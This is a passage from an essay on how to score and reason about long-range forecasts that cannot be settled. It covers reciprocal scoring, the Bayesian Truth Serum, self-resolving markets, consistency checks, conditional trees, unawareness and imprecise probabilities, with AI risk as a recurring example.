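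The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, people paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the lottery group. On the measure that also covers the high and low estimates, the people paid for accuracy did slightly better (p = 0.03). But that measure isn't a proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The group paid for accuracy typically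 gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which could explain its advantage.

The experiment is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so anyone trying to match them was still indirectly trying to predict the truth. When a question will never be settled, each team is only trying to predict the other's forecasts.

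The prizes also couldn't give people knowledge they lacked. The group paid to match the superforecasters typically expected about 122,000 new COVID cases in India on 30 June, while the superforecasters expected about 75,000. The lottery group was slightly closer to the superforecasters' figure, at 117,000.

The second experiment used questions that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate, assuming the government introduced that policy immediately. The researchers specified immediate introduction because asking about deaths "if the government mandates masks" would be misleading. Governments are more likely to mandate masks in a bad outbreak, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without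 one.

The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of their rankings fit later research, such as the low value they put on banning gatherings of more than 50 people. They also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

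The forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy, which could be checked against reported deaths. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Skilled people can therefore meet every requirement of reciprocal scoring and still be wrong by a factor of three, though this doesn't show that their ranking of the policies was wrong.

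### The focal-point objection

Paying people to agree gives them a reason to choose any answer they think others will choose. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three forecasters choose the same one of these answers, none of them can gain by switching alone.

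The usual defence is that the accurate answer is itself the focal point, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if the teams all expect one another to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the stable one. Karger and colleagues prove a version of this under two assumptions. The first is that at least one person always does the serious modelling and the others know it. The second is that everyone believes careful work would lead the others to the same answer as their own.

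That last belief is reasonable for next month's oil price but not for the risk of extinction from AI, where people who have thought carefully for years know that others disagree with them. Karger and colleagues' own model shows what happens then. Suppose a forecaster cares about the squared distance from the truth with weight α, and about the squared distance from the others' average with weight π. The best report is

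report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster's own evidence is their best guess about what everyone else has seen, so their estimate of the risk equals the average they expect from the others, and they do best by reporting it honestly. But someone who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth should report 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

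Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has found an important article in an obscure language might ignore it because they expect the other team not to know about it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if the forecaster has an unusual idea that each of them has only a 0.1% chance of thinking of, there is a 95% chance that they all miss it. So the method works worst for original ideas, which may be what forecasters need most when predicting an unfamiliar world.

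In practice, people may not exploit these incentives much. After the COVID experiment, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from what they believed by about 15% on average.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who were best at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not by itself show that the lower estimates are better, although some evidence suggests that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-range questions.

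But the same pattern could appear even if the low estimates were wrong. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everybody guesses it by going halfway from their own estimate to the actual median. Someone whose estimate is 1% will be right, while someone at 21% will guess 11%. Nobody can be more than one percentage point below the median, so nearly all the bad guesses will come from people with high estimates. Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it. This shows that they misjudged the other participants, but they could have done so even if they were right about AI. The organisers are testing whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of long-range accuracy, but the test will take decades.

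### Surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring penalises people for holding unusual views. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a method that can reward them. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Their score is

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here k is the person's own answer, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part is positive if the answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. In the second part, yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j, and α sets how much the predictions count. This part is zero if the person's predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

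For example, suppose a website asks thousands of people whether machines will do most scientific research in 2100. They all agree beforehand that the evidence for "yes" is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that it will have convinced 40% of people if it is strong and 10% if it is weak. Someone who is convinced treats their own reaction as a sign that the evidence is strong. By Bayes' rule, they think the evidence is 80% likely to be strong, so they predict that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of people will say yes. Someone who isn't convinced thinks the evidence is 40% likely to be strong and predicts 22%.

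If the evidence is strong, 40% of people say yes, compared with an average prediction of 26.2%. "Yes" is surprisingly common and scores ln(0.40/0.262) = 0.42, even though most people say no. The table shows this part of the score for each answer.

| Answer | If the evidence is strong | If it is weak | Expected by someone convinced | Expected by someone unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.42 | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
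| No | −0.20 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Both kinds of people expect to do better by answering honestly. Prelec proved that in large groups, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

The proof relies on a common prior, meaning that everybody would have the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence. Without it, a false answer may have a higher expected score than an honest one. Suppose somebody is convinced that machines will do most research, but attributes this belief to their unusual temperament and is sure only 10% of people agree. They would expect a score of −0.83 for an honest "yes" and +0.16 for a false "no". The assumption is doubtful for forecasts about a singularity, because people who disagree about one often have different views about how to weigh the same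 evidence.

A surprisingly common answer can be false even when everybody is honest. In the example, the scores would be the same if 40% of people found the case convincing because it is well written rather than because it is right.

### Letting the last trader decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the truth. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast there is some chance that the market closes, so nobody knows whether they will be last. The organisers then score all but a few of the traders with the formula

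r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q),

where q is the trader's probability and r is the final one.

Suppose a trader believes the probability is 30% and thinks later traders will have further evidence that could move the forecast to 60% or 20%. If the trader trusts them to use the evidence well, the trader must expect the final forecast to average 30%, for instance with a 25% chance of 60% and a 75% chance of 20%. Otherwise the trader could predict which way the forecast would move, and should already have moved it. The expected payment for reporting q is therefore 0.3 ln q + 0.7 ln(1 − q). This is the expected log score of somebody who believes 30%, so reporting 30% is best for the same reason as before.

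The support for this method is a mathematical proof, not an experiment. The proof shows that traders have no reason to lie if they share a common prior and believe that everyone else is honest. If a trader expects later traders to dismiss an idea and give a final forecast of 5%, the trader does best by reporting 5%, regardless of their own belief.

The method also assumes that the last trader knows more than the earlier ones. This makes sense if each trader brings a separate piece of evidence, as when many people each know something different about a company. But if a hundred people trade on what life will be like after a singularity, the last trader may have seen many opinions and hardly any evidence.

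### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks test coherence, so they don't require other people's opinions. Suppose the forecaster who gave 30% to a superhuman machine by 2030 and 20% to one by 2040 is willing to bet at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the machine exists by 2030, and buy from them a 20-cent ticket that pays $1 if it exists by 2040. The forecaster is then down 10 cents.

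If the machine arrives by 2030, each side owes the other $1, so the payments cancel. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, neither side owes anything. If it arrives between those dates, the forecaster owes another $1. So the forecaster loses at least 10 cents whatever happens, and anyone can work this out today.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to AI systems that may be too capable for people to check their answers directly. Consistency checks are one of the few ways people can find mistakes in the judgment of a more capable system. GPT-4's forecasts had sports records getting worse in some years, although a record can only stay the same or improve. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were effectively identical. At least one evaluation in such a pair must be wrong, and a person can see this without being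 able to evaluate either position.

Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned the sure loss into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for $1.20 in total and pay out no more than $1. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the model is. Paleka and colleagues found that models that were more consistent by such measures tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had settled. They also published a set of questions that will settle by 2028, so that others can check whether the relationship holds over a longer horizon.

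This correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, but the correlation probably exists partly because more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. Making one model more consistent might therefore improve its accuracy much less than the correlation suggests.

In the election example, the direct benefit is guaranteed but tiny. If exactly one of the two parties will win, forecasting 60% for both gives an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. Cutting both to 50% gives 0.25, whoever wins. Somebody who knew enough about the election to give the winner 90% and the loser 10% would have scored 0.01.

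Later work has improved both accuracy and consistency. Researchers trained a fairly small language model on forecasting questions and tested it on events from May to August 2025. Training made the model about as accurate and well calibrated as much larger commercial models, and made its long-range forecasts much more consistent. Nobody yet knows whether those long-range forecasts are more accurate.

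### Questions that settle sooner

Forecasters can also look for early events that ought to change a long-range forecast. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest arranging such events in a conditional tree. One of their trees branches first on whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then on whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045. Each branch ends with the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070.

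To choose between possible questions, they ask a panel for the probability of the final outcome X if an early event A happens, and again if it doesn't. They then calculate

evidence ratio = |average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| / (ε + average spread).

The spread is the standard deviation of the panel's answers in each case, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose three forecasters say that X has a 10%, 12% or 14% chance if A happens, and a 3%, 4% or 5% chance if it doesn't. The averages are 12% and 4%, the standard deviations are 2 and 1 percentage points, and the ratio is about 8/1.5, or 5.3. For comparison, the ratio is close to zero for a tree from Karger and colleagues that begins with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

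The ratio leaves out how likely A is. Karger and colleagues note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but is so unlikely that asking about it would rarely teach us anything. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change the risk. If A has probability a, the average amount by which a forecaster should expect their probability of X to change is

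2a(1 − a) × |P(X if A) − P(X if not A)|.

With a = 25% and the averages above, this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 8, or 3 percentage points. For an event that has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening and would raise the risk by 50 percentage points, it is 0.001 points.

A tree also commits forecasters to updating in a particular way. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 25% chance, and gives X a 12% chance if A happens and a 4% chance if it doesn't. To be consistent, they must currently put X at 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%. If A happens and they stay at 6%, they should explain why. Moving to 12% shows that they are following their earlier forecast, but it doesn't show that 12% is right.

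The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The questions that would settle by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). This measure of informativeness reflects how much the eight superforecasters expected the answers to change their estimates, so it doesn't show whether those changes would make the estimates more accurate.

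Even well-chosen questions may not resolve much disagreement. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. Near-term events apparently do little to change forecasters' long-run views, so we can't expect many of these disputes to be over by 2030.

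*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes combining several of these methods on a worldwide platform for forecasts up to 2050. It addresses the problem that distant rewards are a weak incentive. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026. Its solution borrows from futures markets, where traders agree on a price for goods to be delivered later but settle their gains and losses every day at the current price.

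On the proposed platform, language models would turn vague predictions into questions with dates, measures and sources. The platform would then score each forecast periodically, using early indicators and the opinions of later forecasters. People could also sell their positions instead of waiting until 2050.

Zhang and colleagues recognise the main weakness of their proposal, which is that nothing in 2030 keeps a forecast about 2050 close to the truth. The price of a wheat future, by contrast, has to approach the price of actual wheat by the delivery date. A trader might pay 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if an event happens by 2050, then sell it a year later for 30 cents. The trader makes a 50% profit whether they foresaw new evidence or a passing fashion. Zhang and colleagues hope that methods such as the Truth Serum can serve as an "artificial anchor", but those methods also compare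 opinions with other opinions. They sensibly want the platform to keep provisional scores separate from scores based on facts. The proposal has no results so far.

### Agreed, coherent and wrong

A hypothetical example shows how all these methods can miss the same mistake. One hundred forecasters, in two teams of 50, estimate the probability that world economic growth will exceed 30% a year by 2060. Ninety-nine have studied the same century of steady growth and say 2%. They also agree that an early indicator has a 10% chance of appearing by 2035, and that they would raise their forecast to 11% if it appeared and lower it to 1% if it didn't. These numbers are coherent, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Because the 99 agree exactly, their spread is zero and the indicator's evidence ratio is limited only by ε.

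The remaining forecaster says 60%, because she alone has thought of a way for machines to speed up their own manufacture. Suppose 60% is the correct probability given everything anyone could know today.

| Measure | The 99 | The dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the other team's median (lower is better) | 0 | 0.34 |
| Score against a final market forecast of 2% (higher is better) | −0.10 | −0.91 |
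| Truth Serum score for the answer to "Is it more likely than not?", if everybody predicted 1% would say yes | 0 | 0 |
| Sure loss from inconsistency | None | None |
| Expected Brier score in 2060 (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Reciprocal scoring and the market both rank the lone dissenter last, so until 2060 she would earn more by saying 2%. The Truth Serum and the consistency checks can't distinguish her from the other 99. Most lone dissenters are wrong, so trusting the 99 may still be a good policy if we know nothing else. But this dissenter's advantage comes from an idea that the others lack, and none of these scores measures that.

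## Assigning probability to possibilities nobody has described

The lone dissenter could give her idea a probability because she had thought of it. The other 99 could at most have set aside some probability for "something we haven't thought of". Statisticians have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether such a probability is useful.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

The economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Someone who bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn faces risk if they know it contains 30 red balls and 70 black ones. If they don't know the proportions, they face what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought many business decisions involved this kind of uncertainty, because each is too unusual to belong to a class of similar cases. Many Bayesians play down the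 distinction, since anyone who has to decide whether to bet on red must act as if red had some probability.

In both cases the person knows that the ball will be red or black. Someone who reaches into the urn and pulls out a door key was unaware of that possibility, and so hadn't assigned it any probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) study how people's beliefs should change after such a discovery. Columbus presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but Karni and Vierø point out that he couldn't have considered discovering a new continent.

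### The catch-all problem

A missing possibility can ruin the probabilities of all the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

To calculate P(E), we add up P(H) × P(E given H) for every hypothesis that might be true, so the list has to be complete.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless, and she initially considers both equally likely. All five tests are positive. The chance of that is one in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, so she becomes more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated,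 which would make every test positive. If she had given this a 1% chance at the start, she would now be about 98% sure of it and would know almost nothing about the kitchen.

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed covering undescribed possibilities by adding "something else" to the list. George Barnard, another statistician, replied by asking for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" is too vague to predict anything. Part of the discussion appears online as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

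Suppose the inspector had set aside 5% for "something else" and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. If x is the probability of five positive tests given "something else", then

P(careless given five positives) = (0.475 × 0.00032) / (0.475 × 0.00032 + 0.475 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.05x).

The probability that the kitchen is careless is almost 100% if x is zero and 0.3% if x is one. Because she has allowed for the unknown, she can no longer say whether the kitchen is probably careless. She can still say that "careless" is 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", because x changes both probabilities by the same factor.

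Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian who took part in the same discussion, was content with comparisons of this kind. He treated every probability as conditional on the list being complete, and would add a new hypothesis when somebody thought of it. Barnard objected that we then can't compare a probability of one third from one list with one third from another. Good, who was also there, suggested a conditional bet, in which everyone gets their money back if the condition fails. The forecasting equivalent is "a 70% chance of prosperity, provided that one of my five scenarios happens". We can score that only if one of the five happens, so the score wouldn't penalize a forecaster for leaving out the most important possibility.

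Savage thought the catch-all was workable only for people who honestly believe that "something else" is improbable. That belief is reasonable for most laboratory work, but Vinge's thesis is that something nobody has described is likely to happen, so Savage's condition fails here. Savage also noticed that a question can assume an incomplete list of possibilities. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one, although for all Savage knew it might turn straight into gas. Someone who asks for the size of the world economy in 2150 makes a similar assumption.

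De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks philosophers have exaggerated the problem, because we can know things about a possibility without being able to describe it. Suppose you have heard only of novels and poetry collections, and a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book. You have good reason to think it is neither. This argument is convincing for the probability of the catch-all. The inspector could likewise justify her 5% by finding out that one inspection in twenty goes wrong for a reason nobody expected. To narrow down x as well, she would need to know how often the tests were positive in those inspections. Nobody has a similar record of surprises after a singularity.

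People may also set aside too little probability for possibilities nobody has described. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems stop a car from starting. When the researchers left several major causes off the list, people gave "all other problems" much less extra probability than the missing causes warranted.

### Theories nobody had thought of

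Scientists have often worked with incomplete lists of possibilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether light had to be either particles or waves, or could be something else. In quantum physics, light behaves partly like both, but neither description fully accounts for it.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that such cases are typical. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when a theory that later scientists accepted would have explained the same evidence at least as well. Darwin, for example, suggested that particles from all over a parent's body gather in the reproductive organs and carry its traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford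 concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

Some critics reply that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's time, and that a young researcher can become famous by finding an alternative to an accepted theory, so fewer alternatives should remain undiscovered. This is plausible but hard to check, because we can't count the theories no one has thought of.

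A better reply is that new theories usually preserve the successful predictions of the old ones, as relativity did with most of Newton's. If this pattern holds, unconceived alternatives mainly threaten predictions about untested conditions, such as life after a singularity.

### Estimating the chance of something new

There is a way to estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. If someone has observed N cases, and n₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

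P(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N.

Suppose a collector has caught 200 butterflies in a valley. They belong to 30 species, eight of which she has caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 8/200, or 4%. To see why, take each of the 200 butterflies in turn and pretend that she caught it last. It would have been a new species in eight cases out of 200.

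A forecasting organisation could use the same method to decide how much probability to set aside for "something else". If it sorted 200 failed forecasts by cause and 30 of the causes appeared only once, it should expect about 15% of its next failures to have a new cause. It could test the method by making the estimate from the first 150 failures and checking it against the last 50.

The estimate assumes that all the cases come from the same source. If the collector flies to another continent, almost every butterfly she catches will be new to her, but the formula still gives 4%. Suppose her first 20 catches there belong to 20 new species. If she adds them to her old record, the estimate rises only to 28/220, or about 13%. If she starts a new record, it is 20/20, or 100%, which is much closer to the truth. She can make this correction because she knows she has changed continents and has already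 caught butterflies there. A forecaster writing before a singularity has no observations from after it, so they can't correct their estimate this way.

The estimate also depends on how finely she sorts the butterflies. If she classified them by the exact pattern on their wings, all 200 would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Vinge's analogy, the rise of humankind, also gives 100%, because it is one event of one kind (1/1), but a percentage calculated from a single case is unreliable.

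### Making room for a new idea

Once somebody has described a new possibility, other people have to take probability away from the old ones. Karni and Vierø's rule for doing this, which they call reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the old probabilities in the same ratio:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that humans will do most scientific research in 2100 and a 40% chance that trained neural networks will. Then she reads Hanson's book and decides there is a 20% chance that emulated human brains will do it. Under the rule, her other probabilities fall to 48% and 32%, still in the ratio of three to two. Karni and Vierø derive the rule mainly from the assumption that discovering a new outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences between bets that differ only in what they pay under the old outcomes.

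The rule doesn't specify where her 20% should come from. Karni and Vierø accept this, but answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify starting probabilities either. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modeled beliefs about the chance of discovering something that is currently unimaginable, and showed how someone's choices could reveal those beliefs. From those choices we could learn how much probability a person sets aside for the unknown, but not whether it is the right amount.

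Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rational people often break the rule. In one of their examples, your partner says she is working late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You think there is an 80% chance that they are having an affair and a 20% chance that they are just good friends. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. The rule would keep the ratio at four to one, but you might reasonably change the probabilities to 30% and 70%, because a party would explain what you saw without an affair.

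A defender could say that you first make room for the party while keeping the ratio, and then immediately learn something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since you haven't observed anything new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, uses two different stages. He thinks we first need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes, and then a rule for extending their beliefs to the new set.

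Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio should stay the same when the new idea is irrelevant to comparing the old ones. Ideas about a singularity will often be relevant. If scientists could emulate a brain, they might also learn how to build better neural networks, and that would be a reason to raise the 32% relative to the 48%. So a forecaster who changes the ratio hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but it is fair to ask her why she changed it.

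### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a forecaster who has a detailed argument for a very small probability. Even if the forecaster can't think of anything wrong with the argument, there may be a flaw in it. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

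An estimate of the risk from terrorism shows how much the second term can matter. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the observed death tolls cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. titotal doesn't take the result seriously, partly because a slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability a thousand times smaller.

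The result could also be much too low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the curve is right, and that the risk is one in a million if it is wrong. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.000000003 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in 10 million. This is 34 times the original figure, and 97% of it comes from the possibility that the curve is wrong. The same reasoning applied to Roodman's one chance in 10⁶⁹ that growth never reaches infinity. It matters much less for moderate probabilities. If an argument gives a risk of 10%, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it is flawed and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is 9.5%.

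Ord and his colleagues point out that an estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, in the model based on it or in the calculation, so checking the arithmetic isn't enough. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The formula's weakness is that P(X given not A) is another catch-all. In the terrorism example, if the risk when the curve is wrong were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the overall risk would be one in 10,000. The formula is better for criticising a forecast than for making one. Someone who claims a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance must be nearly certain that their argument is sound, or have a separate reason to think the risk would be tiny even if it weren't. We can ask for that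 justification without waiting for the outcome.

### Cowen and Alexander

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without any truly radical technological change. He expected AI to end that, and he thought nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such changes. He asked how well people had foreseen the final effects of fire or the printing press. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a version of the essay for The Free Press, he recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", in response to people who predict a high risk of extinction.

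The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander is right that this doesn't follow, since someone with no idea what will happen can't rule out disaster. Cowen less clearly made that argument. The words "Therefore, it'll be fine" are Alexander's summary, and Cowen also supported work on making AI safer.

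Cowen comes close to the fallacy when he says that going ahead with fire was good on balance. People can say that only about technologies humanity has survived.

Every specific scenario is unlikely, but that doesn't tell us the risk of extinction. If there are 1,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 0.1%, the risk is 20% if 200 of them end in extinction and 0.2% if two do. Someone who is agnostic about which scenario will happen still has to estimate how many end in extinction, and the two sides disagree about that number.

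For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are the ones who are now worried. Their record is some reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about the consequences, which Cowen thinks nobody can predict. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with more accurate short-run forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

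### Why ignorance doesn't give a number

The principle of indifference is the rule that, if we know nothing, we should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If humanity either survives AI or doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the possibilities are extinction, stagnation and prosperity, it is 33%.

The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that the world economy will grow by between 1% and 10% a year. If every growth rate in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that growth will be above 5.5%. But we could also describe the range as a doubling time of between roughly seven and 70 years. If every doubling time is equally likely, the chance of growth above 5.5% is only about 9%, and knowing only the range gives us no reason to prefer one description to the other.

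Some people prefer a modest-sounding default, such as 5%. titotal imagines asking Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, for the chance of an enormous eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's humility makes him overestimate the risk about 700-fold. The same approach would lead him to overestimate the risk of almost any rare event.

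But geologists can estimate the risk at Yellowstone partly because they know about earlier eruptions. Nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI, so the Yellowstone example shows that 5% is a bad default, but not that the risk from AI is small. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage, so many people probably don't have a precise probability in mind.

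### Ranges instead of numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. Someone with imprecise probabilities might say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. This is more than agnosticism, because it rules out 50%, but it doesn't distinguish 2% from 3%. Wenmackers and Romeijn similarly leave both the catch-all's probability and its predictions indefinite. In the food inspector's case, leaving x open gives a range from 0.3% to almost 100%, even with the catch-all fixed at 5%.

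Evidence doesn't always narrow a range of probabilities. Suppose we observe something that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If our probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 20% before, it now ranges from about 0.9% to 69%. Someone whose range includes every probability strictly between 0% and 100% will have the same range after updating, and so will learn nothing, unless the evidence settles the question completely.

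Ranges are also hard to score. A forecast of 10% to 30% has a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.09 if the event doesn't happen, and between 0.49 and 0.81 if it does. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 or 0.64, which falls within the range of scores in each case, so we can't say which forecast was better. A judge could score the midpoint, but that reduces the range to a single number. A judge who only checked whether the observed frequency fell inside the range would give a perfect score to "between 0% and 100%", unless wide ranges were penalized.

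### Cluelessness

Imprecise probabilities are central to philosophers' debate about whether we can know which actions will make the distant future better. G. E. Moore was already doubtful in 1903, when he wrote that no rational person would be guided by a forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most (quoted in Tarsney 2023, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*).

Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. If you help someone cross the road, you may change whom they meet and eventually which people are born, and one of those people might become a tyrant. But you are just as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth, so it seems reasonable to ignore both possibilities. Saving children's lives in a poor country is a harder case. It may affect the country's population, economy and politics for generations, and we have specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be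 good and others bad. They don't obviously cancel out, and we don't know how to weigh them. If our probabilities are imprecise, the overall effect may be positive under some of them and negative under others.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health. In one of his models, preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if the chance that some later event cancels the benefit is below about one in 7,400 a year. No one has a forecasting track record that could distinguish one in 7,400 from one in 1,000 for a civilisation thousands of years from now. If our range of probabilities includes both, we can't say which use is better.

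We could instead give each rate a probability and average the results. A small chance that the benefit lasts for an extremely long time may then determine that average. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

Anthony DiGiovanni has recently argued that unawareness makes the problem worse. Greaves's examples concern effects we can describe but can't weigh, whereas many of the most important effects of our actions may be ones nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni denies that we can assume the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because having no reason to expect more of one than the other is different from having a reason to think they are equal. This seems right, and assuming that they cancel out is the same mistake as using the principle of indifference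 to get 50%. But the argument applies to every option, including doing nothing, so it doesn't support leaving the future alone. Philosophers disagree about how to choose between options when their ranges overlap.

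## Scenario planning and the evidence for it

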